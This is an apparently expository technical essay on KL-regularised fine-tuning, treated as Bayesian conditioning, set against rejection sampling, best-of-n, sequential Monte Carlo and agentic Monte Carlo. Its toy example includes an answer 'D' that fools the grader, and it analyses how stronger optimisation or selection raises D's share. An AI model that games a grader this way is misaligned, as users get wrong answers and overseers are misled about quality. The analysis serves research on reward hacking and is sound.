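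The target has the same mathematical form as π*. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) derives the optimum of the KL-regularised objective as a special case of a result about distributions of the form π0(x) · exp(λ · φ(x)) / Z, where φ(x) is a feature of the output. Setting φ to the reward and λ to 1/β gives π*. Setting φ to 1 for biographies of women and 0 for the rest, and λ to ln 9, gives the target in this example. A reward of ln 9 per biography of a woman, at β = 1, would therefore produce an even split from this base model. The same reward would produce 75% from a base model that starts at 25%, so it meets the requirement for only one starting proportion.

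The multiplier's dependence on the prior is the main departure from Bayes' rule. A likelihood describes how evidence relates to hypotheses, so it should be the same whatever anyone believed beforehand. Another difference is that imposing the requirement a second time does nothing, whereas a second independent piece of evidence for the same conclusion should strengthen it.

The order in which requirements are imposed can matter too. Suppose that 60% of the base model's biographies of women and about 27% of its other biographies are about scientists, and that a developer wants half of all biographies to be about women and 60% to be about scientists. Imposing the first requirement and then the second leaves 56% about women, while the reverse order leaves 70% about scientists. Neither order meets both requirements, so the developer has to impose them together.

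Ziegler and colleagues used a controller that adjusted β to reach a fixed KL divergence. This procedure does not follow Bayes' rule, even though every distribution it targets has the form of π*. If the designers had doubled every reward, the β needed to reach that divergence would also have doubled, and the optimum would have stayed the same. Under Bayes' rule, evidence twice as strong should not produce the same response.

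### When outcomes depend on chance

A model that uses tools or talks to people controls only part of what happens. Suppose it can choose a safe action, which always earns 1, or a risky one, which earns 3 or −3 with equal chance. The base model chooses each action half the time, and β is 1. There are three possible transcripts:

| Transcript | Probability under the base model | Reward | Probability after reweighting by exp(reward) |
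|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 0.50 | 1 | 0.213 |
| Risky action, good luck | 0.25 | 3 | 0.785 |
| Risky action, bad luck | 0.25 | −3 | 0.002 |

In the reweighted distribution over whole transcripts, the model takes the gamble about 79% of the time, and the gamble pays off in 99.8% of those cases. Training the model cannot produce that success rate. With the real odds, a model that gambled 79% of the time would earn 0.21 on average, less than the base model's 0.50.

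The KL-regularised objective uses the real odds. The safe action has a reward of 1 and the risky one has an average reward of 0, so the optimal policy chooses the safe action with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%, and its expected reward is 0.73.

*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) uses a similar one-step example to show that conditioning on optimality and regularised reinforcement learning differ when rewards are random. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes the same bias in planning towards a goal. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the optimism "an artifact of exact inference in the model, not a feature".

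The inference is correct. If we shift the rewards so that the highest is zero, the safe action has a 13.5% chance of counting as optimal and the risky one has a 50.1% chance, so someone who learns only that a transcript counted as optimal should bet that it contains the risky action. The problem comes from defining "optimal" by the exponentiated reward of the actual outcome, which makes one very good result worth many ordinary ones.

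A record of only success or failure does not have this effect in a single decision. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) analyses a method that conditions a model's behaviour on observed success. In a one-step case, this multiplies each action's probability by its success rate and renormalises. If a model is equally likely to choose a safe action that succeeds 60% of the time and a risky one that succeeds 50% of the time, the safe action's share rises from 50% to about 55%.

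Conditioning on a particular high score is much more dangerous. In the table, only the gamble can earn 3, so a model conditioned on earning 3 would always gamble and earn nothing on average. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) discusses such failures under the term trajectory "luck", along with earlier work that improved behaviour by separating the randomness a model controls from the randomness it doesn't.

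The exact optimum for many steps makes the same separation. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, gives it in terms of two quantities. Leaving out the discount on later rewards, they are:

Q(s, a) = (reward for action a in situation s) + (average of V over the situations that may follow)

V(s) = β · ln Σ π0(a | s) · exp( Q(s, a)/β )

The optimal model then chooses actions by

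π*(a | s) = π0(a | s) · exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s))/β )

The formula applies the exponential to the model's choices and a plain average to what the environment does, whereas conditioning whole transcripts would apply the exponential to both. When a model only writes text, the average has a single term and the formula reduces to the tilted distribution. When chance events occur, the model still draws each choice from a Gibbs posterior, with the expected future value in place of the reward, but the distribution over whole transcripts is not the base model's distribution reweighted by reward.

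*Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) treats the two cases as ends of a scale, using one penalty weight for changing the model's choices and another for pretending that the environment's odds are different. In the gambling example, setting both weights to 1 gives the 79% preference for risk. As the second weight rises without limit, the real odds return and the risky action's share falls to 27%. A negative second weight gives a pessimistic policy, computed as if the odds were worse than they are, and at −1 the safe action's share is 96%.

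For a language model with tools, the optimum of KL-regularised fine-tuning differs from the posterior over transcripts only where the tools are unpredictable. A calculator returns the same result every time, so it creates no difference, but search results, flaky tests and people's replies vary. Ordinary reinforcement learning still optimises for the right target in these cases, because it averages over what really happens and the environment's probabilities cancel out of the penalty.

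The difference affects methods that select transcripts. One of these, reward-weighted fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate the base model's outputs, weighting each by exp(r/β). Fan proves that for single outputs this method has the same target as KL-regularised training. On the three transcripts in the table, reward-weighted fine-tuning would teach the model to gamble 79% of the time. Noisy ratings can cause the same problem even when the model uses no tools, if a developer exponentiates individual ratings before averaging them. An answer that half the raters love and half hate would then get more weight than one that everybody mildly likes.

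Hwang and colleagues treat a tool-using agent as a posterior over whole transcripts, with the environment's behaviour included in the prior. Their method runs several transcripts in parallel, drops the weak ones and copies the strong ones. They tested it in a simulated online shop, a set of simulated science experiments and a crafting game. Selecting a lucky transcript is legitimate in these simulations because it really occurred and the user can keep it, but a user can't make a real purchase ten times and keep only the best outcome.

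One of their shortcuts also reduces the optimism. In theory, the method should score a half-finished transcript by the logarithm of the average of exp(future reward/β), which is 2.3 for the gamble at β = 1. They instead trained their value model to predict the ordinary average, which is 0 for the same gamble. This avoided a calculation that needs more compute, and they found that it performed well in comparison.

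When the model only generates text and each of H steps earns a reward between 0 and 1, the optimum makes no transcript more than exp(H/β) times as likely as it was under the base model. Liu points out that random transitions also break the argument for this bound. A model may keep choosing actions for their expected future reward and keep getting unlucky, so a transcript can gain probability at every step without ever earning the rewards that would account for the gain.

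### The dispute over what the posterior is for

In 2022, readers of the online version of Korbak and colleagues' paper argued about whether anyone should want a posterior. One commenter accepted the distinction between choosing a target and approximating it, but thought that training should often produce a deterministic model. Even when the facts are uncertain, one answer can look best given the probabilities the model assigns. Another reader contrasted weather forecasting, where the right output is a probability distribution, with finding the shortest path through a maze, where the best path is better than a mixture of good ones.

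The first commenter granted that randomness can help when people sample a model several times and it has no memory of its earlier tries. But the model could then be rewarded for solving the problem given that all the earlier tries had failed. This reward falls as an output becomes more similar to the earlier ones, so it favours variety without needing a penalty. Keeping outputs close to web text seems an odd way to get ten different answers.

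The toy case supports this. A stays 15 times as likely as B, so ten samples at β = 0.5 have only about a 39% chance of including B, although B is just as correct. The penalty preserves the base model's variety, which may not be the variety a user needs.

Those who valued the penalty as protection against bad feedback also defended it by arguing that web text may already roughly match human preferences. If so, fine-tuning only has to adjust the pretrained model, and the reward model only has to be reliable on texts that resemble web text. On this view, a good Bayesian would not trust a reward model blindly and would keep some weight on the prior.

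That argument uses the base model's probabilities, which measure how often a text would occur, as a guide to how good the text is. In the toy case, C has a probability of 0.679 because counting 1 as a prime is a common mistake, and the penalty keeps C likely only for that reason. The penalty does help against D, the answer that fools the grader, because D is rare. Frequency is probably a decent guide to fluency and common sence, but a poor one wherever most people are wrong. The prior should therefore get more weight in some tasks than in others, which a single β does not allow.

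Another argument for the penalty applies when developers want a model that predicts the world. The penalty lets them treat feedback as picking out one conditional distribution of that predictor. Hubinger and colleagues call the corresponding factual claim, that RLHF produces a predictive model conditioned on something rather than an agent of some other kind, the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis". They think training with a KL penalty would ensure this if Korbak and colleagues' result held in practice. This matters to them for safety because they hope to judge such a model by asking what world it is predicting.

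The mathematics supports this hope less than it seems to. A conditional distribution tells people something about a model only if they can say what the condition is. They can when the reward is the logarithm of a probability and β is 1. If the reward is instead an arbitrary score multiplied by 50, the optimum is still a conditional distribution of the base model, but the condition is the outcome of an invented coin toss that corresponds to nothing in the world. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* also casts doubt on the penalty's protective value, arguing that when the base model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy, a KL constraint is no longer reliable for controlling an advanced agent.

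Keeping a conditional distribution also conflicts with good decision-making once a model uses unpredictable tools or talks to people. A model conditioned on high reward would predict that gambles nearly always succeed. A developer who wants sensible decisions has to give up that conditional distribution and use the real odds.

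## Conditioning, rejection sampling and best-of-n compared

A developer can change the distribution of a model's outputs without training the model, by drawing several outputs and keeping only some of them. The selection rule determines the new distribution. One rule gives an exact conditional distribution of the base model, another gives π*, and a third, best-of-n, gives a distribution between these two that depends on how the rewards are spread.

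### Keeping only the outputs that qualify

Hard conditioning keeps only the outputs that have some yes-or-no property, as in the earlier example of texts without curse words:

π0(x | condition) = π0(x) · b(x) / P(condition)

P(condition) is the total probability of the qualifying outputs under the base model, and b(x) is again 1 for those outputs and 0 for the rest. In the toy case, the condition "the answer is correct" has probability 0.32. Conditioning on it raises the probability of A from 0.30 to 0.30/0.32 = 0.9375 and that of B from 0.02 to 0.0625, while C and D fall to 0.

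Rejection sampling draws from this distribution without anyone having to calculate it. The program draws an output from the base model, checks it, throws it away if it fails, and repeats until an output passes. To see why this is exact, write P for P(condition). A single draw is x and passes with probability π0(x) · b(x). The first k draws all fail with probability (1 − P)^k, so the total probability of ending with x is

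π0(x) · b(x) · [1 + (1 − P) + (1 − P)² + …] = π0(x) · b(x) / P

Rejection sampling takes 1/P draws on average, which is 3.1 for a correct answer in the toy case and about 2,000 for a GPT-2 text that contains the word "Paris". That text would be ordinary, without the repetition that came from training on the reward alone. But the next text would take another 2,000 draws, whereas a developer needs to fine-tune the model only once.

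Conditioning multiplies the probability of every qualifying output by the same factor, 1/P, so the conditioned distribution's KL divergence from the base model is exactly ln(1/P) nats, as *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) shows. This is 1.14 nats for a correct answer and 7.6 nats for Paris. No other distribution that always meets the condition is closer to the base model. Rejection sampling needs 1/P draws on average, so each additional nat multiplies the expected number of draws by e.

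### Prompts, endings and factorisations

A prompt is also a condition on how the text begins. It requires no rejection, because a language model's next-token probabilities are already conditional on the preceding tokens. Sampling onwards from the prompt therefore draws from the exact conditional distribution, however improbable the prompt was.

Fixing tokens anywhere else is much harder. Suppose a line of verse must end in "time". The model starts half its lines with "The" and half with "A". Of the lines that start with "The", 90% would end in "time", compared with 10% of those that start with "A". Then 90% of the lines that end in "time" start with "The". A program that samples as usual and forces "time" in at the end would start only half its lines with "The". To get the right proportions, it would have to weight each possible token by the chance that the line will then end in "time", and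 the model does not output that probability.

Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that calculating the probability that a model's output meets a condition is intractable in general, even for a condition as simple as a fixed length. They construct a model that writes a string of random bits, then stops if the bits solve a given logic puzzle and adds one more symbol if they don't. The probability of the shorter length is the fraction of bit strings that solve the puzzle, so a fast method of calculating it for every model would also count the solutions of any such puzzle quickly. That would imply P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

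This is a worst-case result about models built for the purpose, so it is little evidence of how hard it is to get a twelve-syllable line from a chatbot. Rejection sampling is exact, though it can take far too long, so Pachet and Roy are mistaken in listing it among the practical methods whose samples are biased.

Some conditions are easy to state and check but infeasible to sample from. Suppose a text must begin with the two prime factors of a particular 600-digit number. A program can check this with one multiplication. But if the base model guessed 300-digit primes at random, rejection sampling would need more than 10²⁹⁶ draws on average.

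Letting the model choose its own number doesn't help if the number has to come before the factors, because the model must then factor the number to continue. An ordinary program can pick two primes, multiply them, and print the product followed by the primes. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that no efficient token-by-token model comes close to this program's output distribution for large numbers, assuming factoring is as hard as cryptographers usually suppose.

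*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) examines what would remove the obstacle. A model that can insert tokens anywhere could write the factors first and then insert their product before them. Private memory would also help, since the model could choose the primes in memory before writing anything. A small memory adds little, because a memoryless model about 2^k times larger can imitate k bits of memory. A model that reasons in hidden notes before answering has far more memory than that, so the limit should matter mainly for models that answer directly.

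Fine-tuning has the same limit. A reward for writing a large number followed by its factors has a well-defined π*, but perhaps no practical network can produce that distribution directly.

### Drawing from π* exactly

Rejection sampling also works with graded rewards. Let r_max be the highest reward any output can get, and keep a draw x with probability

exp( (r(x) − r_max)/β )

The probability of drawing x and accepting it is then π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) · exp(−r_max/β). The last factor is the same for every output, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalised, and the accepted draws follow π*. This rule implements the biased coin from control as inference as a sampling procedure.

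The average acceptance rate, which *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) also derives, is the mean of exp((r − r_max)/β) over the base model's outputs. In the toy case it falls quickly as β shrinks:

| β | Acceptance rate | Average draws per kept answer | Share of D among kept answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 4.7 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.7% | 18 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 986 | 98.6% |

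At β = 0.1, the program keeps only one in every 22,000 correct answers it draws. Almost all of its work is drawing and rejecting other answers until it draws D, which happens once in 1,000 draws.

The rule requires r_max, which may be hard to find. Someone who draws 200 answers has an 82% chance of never seeing D, and would then probably take the highest reward to be 1. With r_max set to 1, the program keeps every A, B and D it draws, since an acceptance probability can't exceed 1. At β = 0.1, D then makes up 0.3% of the kept answers instead of 98.6%. This mistake happens to help, because it in effect caps the reward at 1.

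The acceptance rule is equivalent to a pass mark that changes at random. For each draw, the pass mark is r_max minus a random number from an exponential distribution with mean β, and the draw is kept if its reward is at least that high. An output whose reward is s below the maximum passes with probability exp(−s/β), as before. At β = 1, the pass mark is 1 or lower for 37% of draws, so correct answers often pass. At β = 0.1, it is above 1 for all but one draw in 22,000, and only D can pass when it is.

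### What happens as β approaches zero

With a yes-or-no reward and a small β, the pass mark almost always falls between 0 and 1, so only a "yes" passes. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) prove in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that π* tends to the hard conditional distribution as β goes to zero. Suppose a perfect checker replaces the reward model in the toy case, giving 1 to A and B and 0 to C and D. The optimal model is correct 56% of the time at β = 1, 78% at β = 0.5 and 99.99% at β = 0.1. At every β, A remains 15 times as likely as B, and rejection sampling takes at most 3.1 draws on average.

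When β is exactly zero, every distribution over the correct answers maximises the objective. But for any positive β the penalty makes the optimum unique, and as β approaches zero, this optimum approaches the distribution over correct answers that is closest to the base model.

With graded rewards, π* tends to the base model conditioned on getting the highest possible reward, which in the toy case is D alone. A developer might instead condition on "reward at least 1":

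| Answer | Base model | Conditioned on reward ≥ 1 | π* at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, common) | 0.30 | 0.935 | 0.013 |
| B (correct, unusual) | 0.02 | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| C (wrong) | 0.679 | 0 | about 0 |
| D (fools the grader) | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.986 |

Conditioning multiplies the probabilities of A, B and D by the same factor, 3.1. It uses the score only to decide whether an answer passes, so D's extra point has no effect. The conditioned model is right 99.7% of the time, while π* is right at most about 86% of the time for any β.

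The tilted distribution does worse here because D's extra point is spurious. If D were a much better answer than A, a developer would want its higher score to raise its probability, but conditioning on "reward at least 1" would leave that probability at 0.3%. Conditioning also needs a well-placed threshold, since "reward at least 2" leaves only D. A fixed threshold suits a reward that separates good outputs from bad ones but is a poor guide to which of the good ones is best.

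### The best-of-n distribution

Best-of-n draws n outputs from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that many papers call this "rejection sampling". Unlike actual rejection sampling, best-of-n always returns an output after n draws, and it generally gives a different distribution.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive that distribution. Let F(x) be the probability that a base-model output scores no higher than x, and F₋(x) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The highest of n rewards is at most r(x) only if all n of them are, which has probability F(x)^n. If no two outputs share a reward, the probability of returning x is therefore

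F(x)^n − F₋(x)^n

When several outputs share a reward, the formula gives their total, and choosing at random among tied draws divides it in proportion to their base probabilities. In the toy case, a draw scores 0 with probability 0.679 and at most 1 with probability 0.999. For n = 16, the method returns C with probability 0.679¹⁶ ≈ 0.002 and D with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 0.016:

| n | Correct (A or B) | C | D |
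|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.320 | 0.679 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.783 | 0.213 | 0.004 |
| 16 | 0.982 | 0.002 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.905 | about 0 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | about 0 | 0.632 |

Accuracy peaks at 98.2% when n is about 15. Beyond that, C has almost disappeared, and extra draws mainly give D more chances to appear. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that for a broad class of selection methods, true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. A developer who can measure true quality on a sample of outputs can therefore search for the best n without worrying about a second peak at a larger n.

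Best-of-n also has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose a program draws one output from the base model, then draws n − 1 more, and keeps the first only if it has a higher reward than all the others. Any of the n draws was equally likely to come first, so the kept output has the same distribution as the best of n. Best-of-n is therefore the base model conditioned on the output having a higher reward than n − 1 fresh draws. When there are no ties, the likelihood is F(x)^(n−1). This interpretation is better than that of π* in one respect, because its likelihood is the probability of an observable event, while the exponentiated reward usually doesn't correspond to one.

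*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) describes the same fact as a tilt by rank, with log F(x) replacing the reward. Best-of-n depends only on the ranking, so raising D's score from 2 to 200 would not affect it, whereas under π* the change would give D almost all the probability.

### How far best-of-n moves from the base model

Researchers often compare methods by how much reward they gain for a given KL divergence from the base model. For best-of-n, the usual formula is

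KL(best-of-n‖base) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula for the best-of-n divergence, ln n − (n − 1)/n, assumes an idealised case in which every output has a tiny probability and no two share a reward. An output's rank, u = F(x), is then spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base model, and best-of-n multiplies the density at u by n · u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of ln(n · u^(n−1)) under best-of-n, which equals ln n plus n − 1 times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n, which gives the formula.

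Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound, although many papers treated it as exact. Their simplest example has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Even if best-of-n returned the better one every time, its KL divergence from the base model would be only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is derived as if every extra draw were a new candidate, but in the example most extra draws repeat an earlier one.

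The toy case has the same problem, because A alone makes up 30% of draws. At n = 16, the exact divergence is about 1.13 nats, but the formula gives 1.84. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that also uses the base probability of the returned output, which averages 1.23 nats here.

The formula can be very accurate for long texts. When all rewards differ and no output has a base probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 16 and δ at one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats. But the formula can be inaccurate when many outputs share a score, even if each output has a low probability. With a yes-or-no check, best-of-n can never move further than ln(1/P) from the base model, however long the outputs are, because at that distance every output it returns passes the check.

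### Best-of-n against the tilted distribution

No distribution earns more expected reward than π* at the same KL divergence from the base model. If one did, it would also score higher on the KL-regularised objective, which π* maximises. In the toy case, π* at β ≈ 0.28 is as far from the base model as best-of-16, so the two make a fair comparison:

| | Best-of-16 | π* at β ≈ 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the base model | 1.13 | 1.13 |
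| Expected reward | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Correct (A or B) | 98.2% | 85.5% |
| C | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| D | 1.6% | 9.4% |

The tilted distribution has 0.03 more reward than best-of-16 because it produces D about six times as often. Using the usual formula would mean comparing best-of-16 with the π* that lies 1.84 nats away, which would make best-of-16 appear to fall 0.20 short of the optimum instead of 0.03.

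The tilted and best-of-n distributions can coincide exactly. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) show in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that, for distinct rewards, this happens only when the base model's shortfalls from the maximum reward follow an exponential distribution with mean β(n − 1), and therefore rate 1/(β(n − 1)). Tilting adds 1/β to this rate, and taking the smallest of n shortfalls multiplies it by n. Both give a rate of n/(β(n − 1)). An exponential distribution is continuous, so a language model with a finite set of outputs can only approximate this case.

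For long outputs, best-of-n approaches π* under much weaker conditions. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves this for tokens drawn independently, which is far from how language models write. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to outputs where each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones and the reward is a sum of local terms. They set n = exp(mδ) for outputs of m tokens and a budget of δ nats per token. The divergence of best-of-n from π*, divided by m, then goes to zero as m grows.

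This may not explain much about best-of-n in practice. At 0.1 nats per token, an output of 100 tokens needs about 22,000 draws, and one of 1,000 tokens needs about 10⁴³. Because the divergence is divided by length, the total can also keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than the output. The simulations in the 2024 paper are more encouraging. With random probabilities and rewards for more than 1,000 possible outputs, best-of-n stayed within 0.01 nats of the matching π* for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten possible outputs, the divergence stayed below 0.5 nats. In the toy case, it is 0.10 nats at n = 16.

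Soft best-of-n is a variant of best-of-n that targets π* more directly. It draws n outputs and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the method's output distribution converges to π* as n grows, with a KL divergence of order 1/n, and that no faster rate holds in general. *Q-Probe* (2024) had already used the same rule with learned scores and explained it as rejection sampling with a fixed number of draws.

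The constant in front of 1/n depends heavily on β. In the toy case at β = 0.5, the theorem guarantees that soft best-of-16 lies within about 0.07 nats of π*. The same guarantee at β = 0.1 requires about 13,000 draws. There, π* returns D 98.6% of the time, but D appears among 16 draws only 1.6% of the time, so no selection rule can return it more often than that. Choosing from n draws can make an output at most n times as likely as it was in a single draw, which matters for safety.

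When a reward model is poor, falling short of its π* may do no harm. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) finds that over-optimising such a reward harms soft selection less than ordinary best-of-n.

Khalaf and colleagues introduced best-of-Poisson, which returns the highest-scoring draw, as best-of-n does, but sets n to one plus a Poisson-distributed number with mean μ. Averaging n · u^(n−1) over these values of n gives (μu + 1) · exp(μ(u − 1)), which is close to an exponential in u. If the rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, u is the reward itself, and the method comes very close to π*. At equal expected reward, its divergence from the base model is at most 0.007 nats larger than that of π*.

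Khalaf and colleagues argue that assuming evenly spread rewards loses little generality, because any reward can be converted into a rank. But the conversion changes the target distribution. In the toy case, A has a rank of 0.999 and D a rank of 1, so tilting by rank treats D as barely better than A, a correct answer. Best-of-Poisson then approximates the π* of the ranks, which in this case is better than the π* of the original scores.

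### Sequential Monte Carlo

All these methods judge an output only after it is finished, which is wasteful when a failure can be spotted early. For example, an answer that begins by listing 1 as a prime is already likely to end up as C. Beirami and colleagues report that selecting among short blocks of text as the model writes generally reaches a similar balance of reward and divergence as selecting among whole outputs, with an n ten times smaller.

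Sequential Monte Carlo is a systematic way to do this. It keeps N partial outputs, called particles, and extends each by a token, a sentence or an action. It then weights each particle by how promising it looks, and draws N new particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights. Particles with high weights tend to be copied several times, and those with low weights tend to drop out. The copies then continue separately, and the cycle repeats until the outputs are complete.

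Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model gets each step right 80% of the time, and a checker can verify each step at once. Only 1.15% of attempts get every step right. Rejection sampling needs about 87 attempts per success, or about 430 steps even if it abandons each attempt at the first error. Sixteen successes would take nearly 7,000 steps. Sequential Monte Carlo with 16 particles replaces failed particles with copies of successful ones after each step, and finishes 16 correct outputs in 320 steps. However, the outputs are not independent, since many of them share the same early steps.

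To sample from π*, the program has to weight each partial output by the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's possible completions, where r is the reward of the completed output. For a yes-or-no condition, the corresponding value is the probability that the completed output meets the condition, which the program needed to choose between "The" and "A". With exact values, a single particle would be enough, because the program could weight each possible next step correctly. In practice the values are estimates, and using many particles helps correct for their errors.

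The value of a partial output should equal the average value of its possible next steps. Suppose estimates of these values violate this by a factor of at most 1 + ε at each step. Zhu and Lu (2026) prove in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* that, in the worst case, any sampler then needs time that grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2T/3) for an output of T steps. Over 100 steps, that factor is about 2 if ε is 1% and about 570 if ε is 10%. Longer outputs therefore need more accurate estimates at every step, and sequential Monte Carlo needs only polynomial time if ε shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

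An estimator that predicts future reward well across prompts may not help sequential Monte Carlo, which only compares partial outputs for the same prompt. In one experiment in *LatticeSMC* (2026), a learned estimator explained 90% of the variation in future reward, yet using it lowered the reward compared with running the same sampler without it. Most of that variation was between prompts, and the estimator was nearly uninformative about differences between partial outputs for the same prompt.

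*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does without a learned estimator. It estimates the future by letting the model write several short continuations, and saves computation by doing this only for weak particles that have been duplicated. With the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, the method solved 87.8% of the problems in a standard coding test and 78.4% in a mathematics test, beating both best-of-n and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. However, the method also raises the base model's probabilities to a power, which favours outputs that were already likely. Its target is therefore not quite π*, and some of the gain may come from this sharpening rather than the reward.

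### Agentic Monte Carlo

In Agentic Monte Carlo, the method of Hwang and colleagues, the particles are transcripts, and a small trained model estimates the reward still to come. Here are some of their average scores with 15 transcripts per task:

| Task | Model behind the agent | One attempt | Best-of-15 | Agentic Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.159 | 0.562 | 0.625 |
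| Online shop | GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| Science experiments | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.013 | 0.311 | 0.347 |
| Science experiments | GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| Crafting game | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.102 | 0.296 | 0.543 |
| Crafting game | GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

Most of the improvement over a single attempt comes from making 15 attempts and keeping the best. Selecting along the way usually adds a smaller gain, though the weak model in the crafting game is the main exception. This second gain depends on training the estimator. When Hwang and colleagues instead prompted an existing model to rate the transcripts, the results were no more reliable than best-of-15.

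Agentic Monte Carlo can also score higher than best-of-n at lower cost. On the science experiments, it scored 0.673 for $0.06 with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, while best-of-15 scored 0.533 for $0.18 with GPT-5.1. With GPT-5.1 as the agent's model, five transcripts were enough for Agentic Monte Carlo to beat a seven-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. When both methods started from the same three-billion-parameter model, it needed 25 transcripts to beat GRPO, and it must generate new transcripts for every task.

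GPT-5.1 did worse with Agentic Monte Carlo than with best-of-15 in the crafting game. Hwang and colleagues suspect that its transcripts were too short and uniformly good for the estimator to learn much from, and that the sampler then discarded some that would have succeeded. Best-of-15 avoids this problem because it runs every attempt to the end.

These scores are weaker evidence about sampling from the posterior than the method's derivation suggests. In theory, the final transcript should be drawn at random according to the weights. The experiments instead report the highest-reward transcript of the 15, so Agentic Monte Carlo ends with its own best-of-n step, applied to a better set of candidates.

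## How trained models differ from the posterior

Unlike best-of-n and the other sampling methods, training has to fit the new distribution into a network, using gradients estimated from a limited number of outputs. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) distinguishes two reasons the trained model can differ from the tilted distribution π*. The network may be unable to represent π*, or gradient steps may fail to reach π* even though the network can represent it.

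### When the model cannot represent the target

Dymetman demonstrates the problem on a model small enough for exact calculation. The model writes three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and receives a reward of 1 if the first and last digits match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences pass, and 35% of the base model's outputs are among them. In the model being trained, the choice of the third digit can depend on the second digit but not on the first. This model cannot represent the base model conditioned on passing, because that distribution requires the third digit to match the first.

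| β | What the trained model writes |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 000 (99.3%) |

As β shrinks, passing the check outweighs staying close to the base model, and copying the previous digit is a reliable way to pass. The six passing sequences that the model stops producing at β = 0.2 make up about 49% of the conditioned base model's output.

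The handicap explains why the model uses only a few sequences, but not why it narrows from three sequences to one. A model that picks a first digit and copies it twice always passes. If it keeps the base model's proportions among 000, 111 and 222, its divergence from the base model is ln(1/P), where P is the three sequences' total probability under the base model. That is smaller than the divergence of a model that writes only 000, so the three-sequence model scores higher on the KL-regularised objective. The handicapped model can approximate the three-sequence model arbitrarily closely, but gradient ascent did not find that solution.

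Dymetman also removed the handicap, so that the model could represent the target. Training from the base model with a small β still led to collapse, but starting from the solution for a moderate β greatly reduced it. Lowering β in stages can therefore give a different result from using a small β throughout, even when the final objective is the same.

### Outputs that never come up

Suppose a base model solves a hard problem once in 100,000 attempts. With a pass/fail reward and β = 0.1, π* multiplies the odds of success by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and solves the problem 18% of the time. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) trained models with eight passes over each problem and 16 attempts per pass. A run of that size would make 128 attempts at the hard problem, with about a 0.1% chance that any of them succeeds. GRPO and similar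 algorithms compare each attempt's reward with its group's average, so they learn nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. The model can still improve on the hard problem by learning from easier ones, but it is not guaranteed to reach 18%.

Missing a rare output can be useful. In the toy case, 128 draws have only a 12% chance of including D, the wrong answer that fools the grader.

Learning from the model's own samples also favours correct answers that are already common. Take the toy case with a perfect checker and set β to zero. Let the model have one adjustable score per answer, with probabilities proportional to exp(score). For a correct answer x, the average gradient on its score is

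π(x) · (1 − accuracy)

At the start, A is 15 times as likely as B, so its score rises 15 times as fast. A is about 60 times as likely as B when the model reaches 90% accuracy, and about 200 times as likely at 99%. Conditioning the base model would have kept the ratio at 15. This calculation uses exact average gradients and a model that can represent any distribution over the four answers, so the change in the ratio is not due to sampling noise or limited model capacity.

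d'Aliberti and colleagues describe this feedback loop and prove a version of it for an idealised model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* also rejects the usual explanation that such collapse comes from too little exploration or too weak a penalty. A small positive β does eventually pull the ratio back to 15 in this example. But the strength of the pull is proportional to β and to B's probability, which by then is tiny, so a run of ordinary length may end long before the correction arrives.

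### A penalty with the wrong gradient

Estimating the KL penalty introduces another source of error. For each sampled output, training code often uses

ρ − 1 − ln ρ, where ρ = π0(x)/π(x)

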